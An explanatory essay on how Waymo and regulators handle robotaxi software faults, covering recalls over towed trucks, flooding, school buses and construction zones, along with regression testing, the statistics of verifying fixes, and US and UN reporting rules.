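Vehicles usually travel in roughly the direction they point. Suppose the software had assumed this of a pickup that was moving at 10 metres per second with its body turned 20 degrees from its path. After two seconds, the predicted position would be 10 × 2 × sin 20°, or 6.8 metres, too far to one side, which is nearly two lanes. The car could then plan to drive through the space where the pickup would actually be. Waymo hasn't published the angle or its prediction method, so this example only illustrates how such an error could arise.

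Engineers can also ask why no earlier test revealed the problem. Correcting the prediction addresses towed vehicles, but other faults may have gone undetected because of the same gap in the tests.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower operating conditions | Can take effect within hours, before anyone knows the root cause | The fault remains, and the company must predict when the conditions will occur |
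| Map edit | Precise, and easy to check | Works only at places on the map, and roads change |
| New or changed rule | Engineers can state when it applies | Doesn't help in situations its author didn't foresee |
| Retraining a network | Can cover situations that are hard to put into a rule | Can change behaviour in unrelated scenes |
| Change to remote assistance | Brings in human judgement | Too slow for emergencies, and people make mistakes |

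Developers often combine these. In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide. The pole stood within the road's boundaries with no hard edge around it on the map, the perception software gave it a low "damage score", it was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

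Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and added the missing edges to its map. Either change might have prevented this crash. Together, they give the car some protection when the map lacks a pole or the software underrates one.

A remedy can combine several measures. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a recall over freeway construction zones in which the company changed which hazards the software prioritized, lowered the vehicles' speed near possible roadworks and gave remote assistance more scope to help.

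### The flooding recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and kept driving, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, and that the flood swept the car into a creek.

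On this account, the car detected the water but responded badly. Better perception might still have helped. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech, quoted in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), said that automated cars, like people, struggle to judge how deep a puddle is. Cars programmed to stop for all standing water would block streets after every shower.

On the same day, before it had a fix, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles. The final remedy was still in development, and in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, the agency told Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have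 filed that report by December.

Restricting operations was a sensible first step, but it depends on predicting where water will collect. On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio incident, heavy rain hit Atlanta. One Waymo car stalled with water almost up to its headlights, and another repeatedly drove through flooded streets before stranding its passenger, a journalist. AccuWeather reports that Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, partly because more storms were forecast.

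The recall describes the defect as affecting "higher speed roadways". If the Atlanta streets had lower speed limits, the events there fell outside that description, and the interim limits may have worked as designed. The events would then suggest that Waymo had defined the problem too narrowly, since a car can also stall in deep water on a slow street.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused service in the city in November after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. If the cars stopped short of the water, they made the safer choice but still blocked the road. A final remedy would have to keep cars out of the water and also keep them from blocking traffic.

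### Why a trained network is harder to correct in one place

A programmer can write a rule that applies only under certain conditions. But in a neural network, the same internal numbers, called weights, affect the output in many different scenes, so changing them to correct one decision can change others.

In an invented example, a tiny network gives each road a "stop score", and the car stops if the score exceeds 0.5. The network adds 0.4 if the road is shiny and nothing for signs of deep water, such as a submerged kerb. A wet road and a flooded one are both shiny, so both score 0.4 and the car drives on in both cases.

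Engineers now train the network on the flooded road alone until its score reaches 0.7. Both features are present in that scene, so standard training raises both weights equally, by 0.15 each:

| | Weight for a shiny road | Weight for deep water | Score for a wet road | Score for a flooded road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Trained on the flood only | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
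| Trained on both scenes | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

After training on the flood alone, the car stops for the flood but also on every wet road. Including the ordinary wet road in the training solves this. Developers therefore mix new examples with large amounts of older driving data when they retrain a real network, but this mainly protects behaviour that the older data represents. Such a network has millions of weights, so nobody can list every scene that a change will affect.

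Adding a rule isn't a fully isolated change either. The rule "stop if there is deep water" still depends on a network to recognise deep water, and a car that stops more often will meet new situations, such as impatient drivers overtaking it. Waymo's recall reports usually describe a remedy only as new software, so outsiders can't tell whether engineers wrote a rule or retrained a network.

### Regression tests and staged release

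Engineers first test a correction on the incident itself, using log replay and closed-loop simulation. They then run regression tests, which check that the new version can still do what the old one could. A common method is to run both versions on a large library of recorded scenes and examine every scene where their decisions differ.

The test library needs plenty of scenes in which the vehicle should drive normally. Suppose a fleet meets 20 impassable floods and 10,000 harmless puddles in a rainy month. The old software stops for 10 of the floods and 10 of the puddles, and the new software stops for 19 floods and 100 puddles. A test using only floods would show correct stops rising from 50 to 95 per cent, but would leave out the 90 extra stops for puddles, any of which could lead to a rear-end crash.

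A developer can then release the update to a few vehicles first and extend it to more if nothing goes wrong. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an incremental release of its school-bus update between 5 and 17 November 2025.

Staged release is better at catching frequent problems than rare ones. If 20 cars each drive 150 miles a day, they cover 15,000 miles in five days. If the update introduced a fault that appears once every 100,000 miles on average, the chance of seeing it at least once over that distance is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14 per cent.

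A slow release also leaves the known fault in vehicles that haven't yet been updated. Waymo deployed software that made its cars less likely to hit gates and chains between 7 November and 26 December 2024. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists collisions with such barriers up to 11 December, when the release was still under way. It doesn't state whether the car in the last collision already had the new software.

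### When a fault becomes a safety defect

Under US law, a manufacturer that decides in good faith that its product has a safety defect must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days of that decision. A company might try to gain time by delaying the decision, but NHTSA holds that the duty also arises when the company *should* have recognised the defect.

Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how often the failure happens and how serious it could be. American courts developed this test for mechanical parts, which may fail in only a few cars. A software fault is in every vehicle running the affected version, so Waymo reported that all 444 of its vehicles had the towed-truck defect, although only two had crashed.

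On 7 February 2024, Waymo's Safety Board decided to file a recall. (The filing misprints the year as 2023.) Waymo could have argued that such a rare and minor problem was not a safety defect, since it had finished updating the fleet by 12 January and its own analysis found the risk very low. But it had discussed the collisions with NHTSA on five dates, the last of them the day of the decision, which suggests that the regulator's view strongly influenced it.

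| Recall | Vehicles | Earliest event listed | Remedy on all vehicles | Decision to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed truck | 444 | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 7 February 2024 |
| Utility pole | 672 | 21 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 5 June 2024 |
| Gates and chains | 1,212 | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | 1 May 2025 |
| Flooding | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 (operating limits only) | 24 April 2026 |

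The number of vehicles mostly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet, so it is a poor guide to how serious each fault was. The gates-and-chains recall took longest. NHTSA opened its evaluation in May 2024, and Waymo decided on the recall almost a year later, four months after the whole fleet had the update.

A more recent recall also came long after the collision that led to it. Waymo filed the recall, which concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand, on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company had completed the software update on 6 November. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that the collision happened on 8 May.

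#### What the report must contain

A recall report must identify the affected products, estimate how many have the defect, describe the defect and its risk, set out the events that led to the decision, and explain the remedy. NHTSA checks these reports for gaps. In *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), a letter about the towed-truck recall, the agency asked Waymo to name the component involved and explain how the company had chosen which vehicles to include. A version of the report dated two days later contains both.

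The form also has a space for the cause. Waymo left it blank or entered "NR", for "not reported", in its filings on the towed truck, the utility pole, gates and chains, flooding and construction zones. The defect descriptions give some information about the cause, such as the four conditions for the pole, but they don't explain why the software worked that way. In its letters on the towed truck and flooding, NHTSA asked for other missing details but not for the cause. Another developer would have little information to help it check its own software for the same fault.

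#### Why a remote update is still a recall

In law, a recall is the notice of a defect and the duty to remedy it, so the term applies even when the remedy is sent over the air and no owner has to bring a car to a garage. Waymo owned all the vehicles in the towed-truck recall and had already updated them, so it had no other owners to notify by post and no repairs left to make.

The filing still put the defect on the public record and committed Waymo to sending NHTSA progress reports. NHTSA also reminded the company that it may not sell or introduce a product with a known safety defect until it has applied the remedy.

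Companies can reasonably complain that the label "recall" makes a problem they corrected in weeks sound as bad as one they ignored for years. But if quick updates didn't count as recalls, a company could correct dangerous faults without telling anyone. Even now, many updates never become recalls, and outsiders rarely see how developers decide which ones should.

### What the UN rules add

The American system mostly acts after a defect appears, while the UN system also regulates how a manufacturer makes changes. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to have a software update management system that an approval authority has assessed. For each update, the manufacturer must check which vehicles can safely receive it, determine whether the update affects anything the vehicle's approval covers, and keep records of what it changed and how it tested the change. If the update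 does affect the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer to protect updates from tampering, and the vehicle to return to its previous software version or a safe state if an over-the-air update fails. The records help reviewers establish which software the vehicle was running on the day of a crash. But a manufacturer could meet all these requirements and still install an update that makes the car brake unnecessarily for puddles.

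The UN rules of June 2026 deal with this more directly by requiring a safety management system, a documented set of processes for identifying hazards, assigning responsibility, controlling changes and learning from vehicles in service. Triage, root-cause analysis and regression testing would be part of it, and auditors check that the company follows these processes in practice. Auditors can confirm that a committee met and engineers ran the tests, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the committee was right to call a particular fault minor.

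If a correction needs new approval, vehicles may keep a known fault for longer. Operating limits help here too, because they let the manufacturer keep its vehicles out of the dangerous situation while the authority examines the new software.

### Turning crashes into tests and examples

Developers can also use reports of crashes involving other companies' vehicles. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected 322 two-party crashes in which the automated system was driving from more than 600 Californian reports. They wrote rules that sort such reports by how the vehicles were moving before the crash. The rules identified 24 types with 98.1 per cent accuracy.

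Just over half of the crashes happened on the approach to a junction, and Li and colleagues identify rear-end and intersection crashes as the key types. A developer can use this to decide which situations to test first, but a type such as "rear-end" is too broad to run in a simulator until someone chooses the speeds, distances and braking.

Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, developed a method for choosing test scenarios. Zhou took 143 filmed crashes in China between two passenger cars, reconstructed how the cars had moved, and concentrated on rear-end crashes, the most common type. Four numbers describe each test: the speed of the automated car, the speed of the car ahead, the distance between them and how hard the car ahead brakes. Dividing the range of each number into steps gave 60,480 combinations.

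The method searches these combinations for dangerous ones instead of testing them all. It repeatedly changes some of the numbers and runs the new test on Apollo, Baidu's automated driving software. It usually keeps the change if the test comes closer to a crash. It sometimes keeps a less dangerous test so the search doesn't get stuck among near-identical crashes. A test counts as safety-critical if the time to collision falls to 2 seconds or less.

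The search found 84.00 per cent of the safety-critical combinations, including 96.83 per cent of the crashes. Zhou reports that this was substantially better than random testing or two other search methods. However, these are percentages of a narrow set of tests, all on a straight, dry road in clear daylight. Zhou also removed extreme values before setting the ranges, so the car ahead never brakes harder than about 1.85 metres per second squared on average, which is gentle. An emergency stop can be four times as hard, so software could pass all these tests and still hit a car that stops suddenly.

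#### Crash reports as precedents

Patrikar and colleagues built a system that lets an AI model use crash reports without retraining. The system gives the model similar crashes and ordinary drives as precedents. To find the closest matches, it rewrites each report from the driver's point of view and breaks it down into the road, the obstacles and the action taken.

The crash reports made the model less cautious. When the researchers withheld them and supplied only ordinary drives, the model recognised 27 per cent of reasonable actions, down from 53 per cent, and caught 68 per cent of unsafe ones, up from 50 per cent. Examples of real failures seem to have helped it correctly classify many assertive actions as acceptable.

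Another version of the system proposes alternatives, such as stopping or moving left, and retrieves precedents for each before it judges the original action. With this change, the model classified 24 per cent of unsafe actions as reasonable, down from 36 per cent, and still recognised as many of the reasonable ones. A reviewer might use precedents similarly when comparing what a car did with what it could have done.

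Patrikar and colleagues found that many errors occurred when no similar crash was available. The model could then treat its absence as weak evidence that the action was safe. They expect a larger collection of reports to help, but it still won't contain a precedent for a new kind of crash.

### The risk of overfitting to one crash

The main objection to learning from individual crashes is that the developer may fix the software for one case without fixing the underlying fault. Engineers call this overfitting. Software that learned to recognise pickups towed backwards would pass a replay of the Phoenix collisions, but might still mispredict the path of a car sliding on ice, which also moves in a direction it isn't facing.

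Engineers can respond by changing details of the crash, such as the angle, speed and type of the towed vehicle, and correcting the software until it handles all the variations. This helps only with the features that someone thinks to vary. Zhou's tests, for example, vary four numbers thousands of times but never include rain or a hard stop.

Developers can also keep some cases back for testing. If a log search finds 40 oddly moving vehicles, engineers might use 25 to develop the correction and the other 15 only to test it. A good result on those 15 is much better evidence than a good result on the original crash, provided that the engineers don't keep adjusting the software until it passes them too. This may have been difficult after the Phoenix collisions, since Waymo considered such encounters exceptionally rare.

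The most convincing response to a finding is to correct the mechanism behind the error rather than the particular scene where it occurred. In the collision behind the manual-traffic recall, the Waymo car followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly hid the officer from view. Engineers could make the software remember an officer's last signal. They could also check what else the software disregards once it is out of view, such as a cyclist who passes behind a bus. Correcting those cases too could prevent crashes that have never happened, but it would change the software's behaviour in far more situations and so need many more regression tests.

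## Checking whether the change worked

A remedy is effective if the fault now occurs less often for the same exposure (how often the fleet meets situations where the fault can occur) and nothing else has become worse. Robotaxis meet far fewer school buses during the summer holidays, so they will pass fewer of them illegally then, even if the software is still faulty. Reviewers therefore need to count failures per encounter rather than per month.

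To check that nothing else has become worse, engineers have to decide beforehand what to measure. If a car now waits longer at school buses, they might count how often other vehicles hit it from behind and how often it blocks a fire engine.

### How many clean encounters are enough

If a failure occurred once in 10,000 encounters before the update, the fleet needs about 30,000 encounters without one before engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate has fallen. If the update changed nothing, the chance of n encounters without a failure would be (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n reaches about 30,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because ruling out a failure rate of p at this confidence level takes about 3/p encounters without a failure.

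A single failure raises the required number of encounters to about 47,000, and a failure can easily occur even after a good fix. An update that halved the failure rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure. One that removed nine tenths of the failures would still have about a one in four chance of at least one failure over the same number of encounters. A failure after an update is therefore poor evidence that the update did nothing.

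The failure rate before the update may also be uncertain. If engineers knew of one failure in 10,000 encounters, the true rate could plausibly have been from 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 400,000. At the lowest of these rates, 30,000 encounters would probably have produced no failures even without the update.

### What simulation can add

A developer can't collect 30,000 road encounters with new software before releasing it. Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October 2025 to release a fix for the school-bus fault, and the first cars received it on 5 November. Waymo reports "successful validation" between those dates but doesn't describe it. A few test cars could not have encountered 30,000 stopped buses in six days, so Waymo presumably relied heavily on simulation or tests on closed roads.

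A simulator can run 30,000 encounters overnight, but the rule of three then gives a limit on the failure rate only in the simulator, not on the road. If engineers made all 30,000 by varying a dozen recorded violations, a run without failures is good evidence about those dozen situations but weak evidence about a bus with an unfamiliar pattern of lights. Running the old software through the same encounters helps check the simulator. If the old software fails once in 10,000 encounters on the road but once in a million in the simulator, a run without failures by the new software is very little evidence that the change worked.

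Simulation also can't reveal problems in anything the engineers assume will work. If the simulated remote agent always answers correctly, no number of runs will reproduce the January 2026 incident in Austin.

### The school-bus case

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students getting off, and along its other side past the extended stop arm. Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

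Since May, Atlanta's school district had recorded six cases of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's district reported 19 since the school year began in August. In one of those, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), a student who had just passed in front of the car was still crossing the road.

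#### A fault that arrived in an update

Waymo traced the behaviour to one of its updates. Its software had long included features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and make the car drive on.

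The correction reached the whole fleet by 17 November and stopped the software from putting this courtesy ahead of staying still. On 2 December, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. The August release may well have improved prediction in other situations, but it made the cars worse at staying stopped for school buses, which Waymo's tests evidently didn't cover well enough.

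#### Violations after the update

Austin's school district had issued its 20th citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four later dates, 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24. Video of the 19 December violation shows a Waymo car slowing but apparently not stopping as an adult and a child cross in front of it (The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*). Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that Atlanta's count had risen to nine by late January.

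Violations continued after the update, and these numbers aren't enough to tell whether it reduced them. If 19 of Austin's 24 violations came in the 13 or so school weeks before 17 November, the weekly rate fell from about 1.5 to 0.9 in the five and a half school weeks that followed. But even if the underlying rate hadn't changed, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer violations in that later period.

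In the 12 January violation, a remote agent wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the agent replied, and another passed it after the Waymo did. The NTSB also lists an incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

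#### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate, and opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. NHTSA's reason, quoted by Chen, was that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The agency also wants to identify what caused the incidents.

The period after the update was much longer than the period before it. There were about 13 school weeks between the start of term and 17 November 2025, and about 35 between then and the opening of the query. If the weekly rate had never changed, roughly three quarters of the incidents would have come after the update, so a bare majority could still mean a large improvement.

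The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026". If the incidents also stopped then, most of them must have happened in the 13 school weeks before the update and the 15 or so after it. In that case, the weekly number hardly fell at first after the update, and later changes would explain the improvement. If incidents continued without citations, the lack of citations is weak evidence that the cars now behave well. This is possible, because the first event that Waymo's recall report links to the fault didn't lead to a citation.

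Outsiders can't tell which of these readings is right because NHTSA treats Waymo's own count and the total as confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the document openly lists only eight Austin citations, far fewer than the district had issued.

#### Why the violations continued

Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

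The fix may be incomplete, and the software may still sometimes decide that the car is in the bus's way. This would appear in the system log but not in a video of the car passing the bus. Some early violations may also have happened because cars had not yet received the update. Waymo told Austin's school district on 5 November that updates were in place, and the district counted five more violations by 20 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The rollout was still under way for most of that time, so a reviewer would have to check which version each car was running.

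There is strong evidence that other faults led to the same result. Atlanta's first violations came months before the August release, so that release can't have caused them. By 10 December, Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the recalled behaviour, while Austin alone had issued 20. At least eight therefore had another cause, or one that Waymo hadn't yet established. Some may have been recognition faults. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars, and Waymo described the work as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions".

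Correcting how the software weighs courtesy against waiting would not have prevented the remote agent's mistake on 12 January. The software queried the agent because it could not confirm whether the signals were active, so better signal recognition might have made the query unnecessary.

The number of vehicles in Waymo's fleet-wide recalls rose by almost half between December 2025 and November 2026. More cars will encounter more buses, so the number of violations can rise even while the rate per encounter falls.

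**Better reporting** is unlikely to explain much in Austin, because the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, before the violations began. It could matter a good deal nationally, because NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) was meant to identify similar incidents, which would add cases that no camera or journalist had recorded.

The NTSB's account suggests human error in one case, and the dates suggest that several others involved faults other than the recalled one. The public evidence can't show how often the recalled fault recurred. NHTSA could find out by grouping the later incidents by mechanism and dividing the number in each group by the number of encounters.

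#### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo has said since December 2025 that its cars do better than people around school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and no collisions. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children use the buses, and says Waymo refused.

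Austin police had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles passing school buses, so Waymo's 24 were about one in 300. Judging that share requires knowing how many of all vehicles' encounters with school buses involved Waymo's cars. If they accounted for one encounter in 100, they broke the rule about a third as often as other vehicles, but if they accounted for one in 1,000, they broke it more than three times as often. Waymo should be able to count at least its own cars' encounters, but it hasn't published the figures.

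Travis Pickford, an assistant police chief for the district, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 per cent of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with these drivers is a little unfair, because its fleet meets far more buses than any one motorist. But the comparison illustrates a real difference, since a fine may be enough to make a person more careful, while a fleet keeps making the same mistake until engineers correct it.

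### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software may have either put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

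Waymo stopped freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles, with the combined remedy described earlier. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

In the autumn, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again. Its new recall filing covers eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The California DMV cited an incident on 5 November in which three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. It also cited one on 6 November in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's (2026) *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

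#### Was it the same fault?

Waymo says the November defect arises in "unusual circumstances" where a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, The Straits Times reports. Waymo has not published a root cause, so the mechanism may be new. The highway patrol incident looks different, since the car had to interpret the movements of police vehicles rather than the meaning of cones.

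The Burlingame incident is harder to separate from the earlier ones. Waymo had defined the June defect by its result, which was cars entering freeway construction zones and driving there at speed. In Burlingame, three cars entered another construction zone. If they were driving at speed, the incident fits that definition, whatever the cause in the software. The June remedy may have corrected both causes that Waymo identified, but it didn't reliably serve its purpose of keeping the cars out of construction zones.

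The 13 spring events fell on only three dates. Cars that meet the same confusing closure are likely to make the same mistake, so it is safer to count three failures than 13. Under the rule of three, three failures in less than six weeks would require about six weeks without another. If Waymo's November list is complete, the fleet went about 14 weeks without one before the events began again in October. The rule assumes that conditions stay the same, but the cars may have driven more freeway miles, met different roadworks or received later software. Some earlier events may also have gone unnoticed.

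#### California's restriction

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the incidents had recurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May events, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt, but it stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed the recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles, and it was still working on the remedy the next day.

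The restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows it has taken "effective corrective actions", as quoted in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV wants evidence that the vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but it doesn't appear to have said how much would be enough. The history of the June remedy suggests that a few weeks without incidents should not be enough.

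Waymo is continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which is a sensible way to gather real encounters with lane closures without leaving road workers to depend on unproven software. For the results to be meaningful, Waymo would have to report how many closures the cars met and count as a failure every time a specialist intervened to keep the car out of a closed lane.

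### Whether other companies learn from it

Other developers could learn from the school-bus recall to check whether a rule about courtesy can override a legal duty to stay still. Waymo's report is detailed enough for a competitor's engineers to work this out. The construction-zone report is less useful to them because "inappropriately prioritizing" other hazards could describe many different errors.

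The NTSB can spread a lesson more deliberately by addressing recommendations to regulators, trade associations and companies that had no part in the incident, though it can't make anyone follow them. It intends to issue some on school buses as part of an investigation it opened in January 2026. At the time, it expected the work to take 12 to 14 months, so other developers may have to wait until early 2027 for its conclusions.

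Under the UN rules of June 2026, manufacturers will report serious occurrences to the authorities. An authority that receives reports from several companies could notice a shared fault and warn other manufacturers. But competitors will learn of the problem only if the authority tells them, and much of the detail is likely to be confidential.

Companies could also voluntarily share what they know. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system run by NASA since 1976, and airlines pool flight data through a federal programme. Through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, some carmakers already give driver-assistance data to an independent organisation, which publishes combined results without naming companies. Anonymity would be much harder to preserve among robotaxi companies because there are so few of them. For example, readers would guess which company operated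 a driverless car that passed a school bus in Austin in 2025, even if the report didn't name it.

Companies have commercial reasons to refuse to share this information. A collection of rare and dangerous situations can take millions of miles of driving to build, and giving it away helps rivals catch up. A company that candidly describes a fault may also harm its reputation more than a rival that stays silent.

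Both sending and receiving a warning carry legal risks. American courts generally don't let an injured person use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, but this protection often doesn't extend to the company's own analysis of what went wrong. If a company receives a warning, fails to act and someone is hurt, the warning could help to show that the company knew of the danger, so its lawyers may prefer not to receive one.

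These objections are strongest against sharing how the software works, and other developers don't need that. They mostly need to know where the bus stood, which lights were flashing, what other traffic did and where the children were. The data on light patterns that Waymo collected with Austin's buses would be a good place to start, since it could help any company's cars without showing how Waymo's software plans a path. Recordings from one company's sensors may not suit another's, but engineers could rebuild the scene in their own simulator and test their software in it.

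NHTSA could ask for this kind of description with every recall report, so companies would not have to decide whether to volunteer it. The reports would still leave out near misses and the many corrections that never become recalls.
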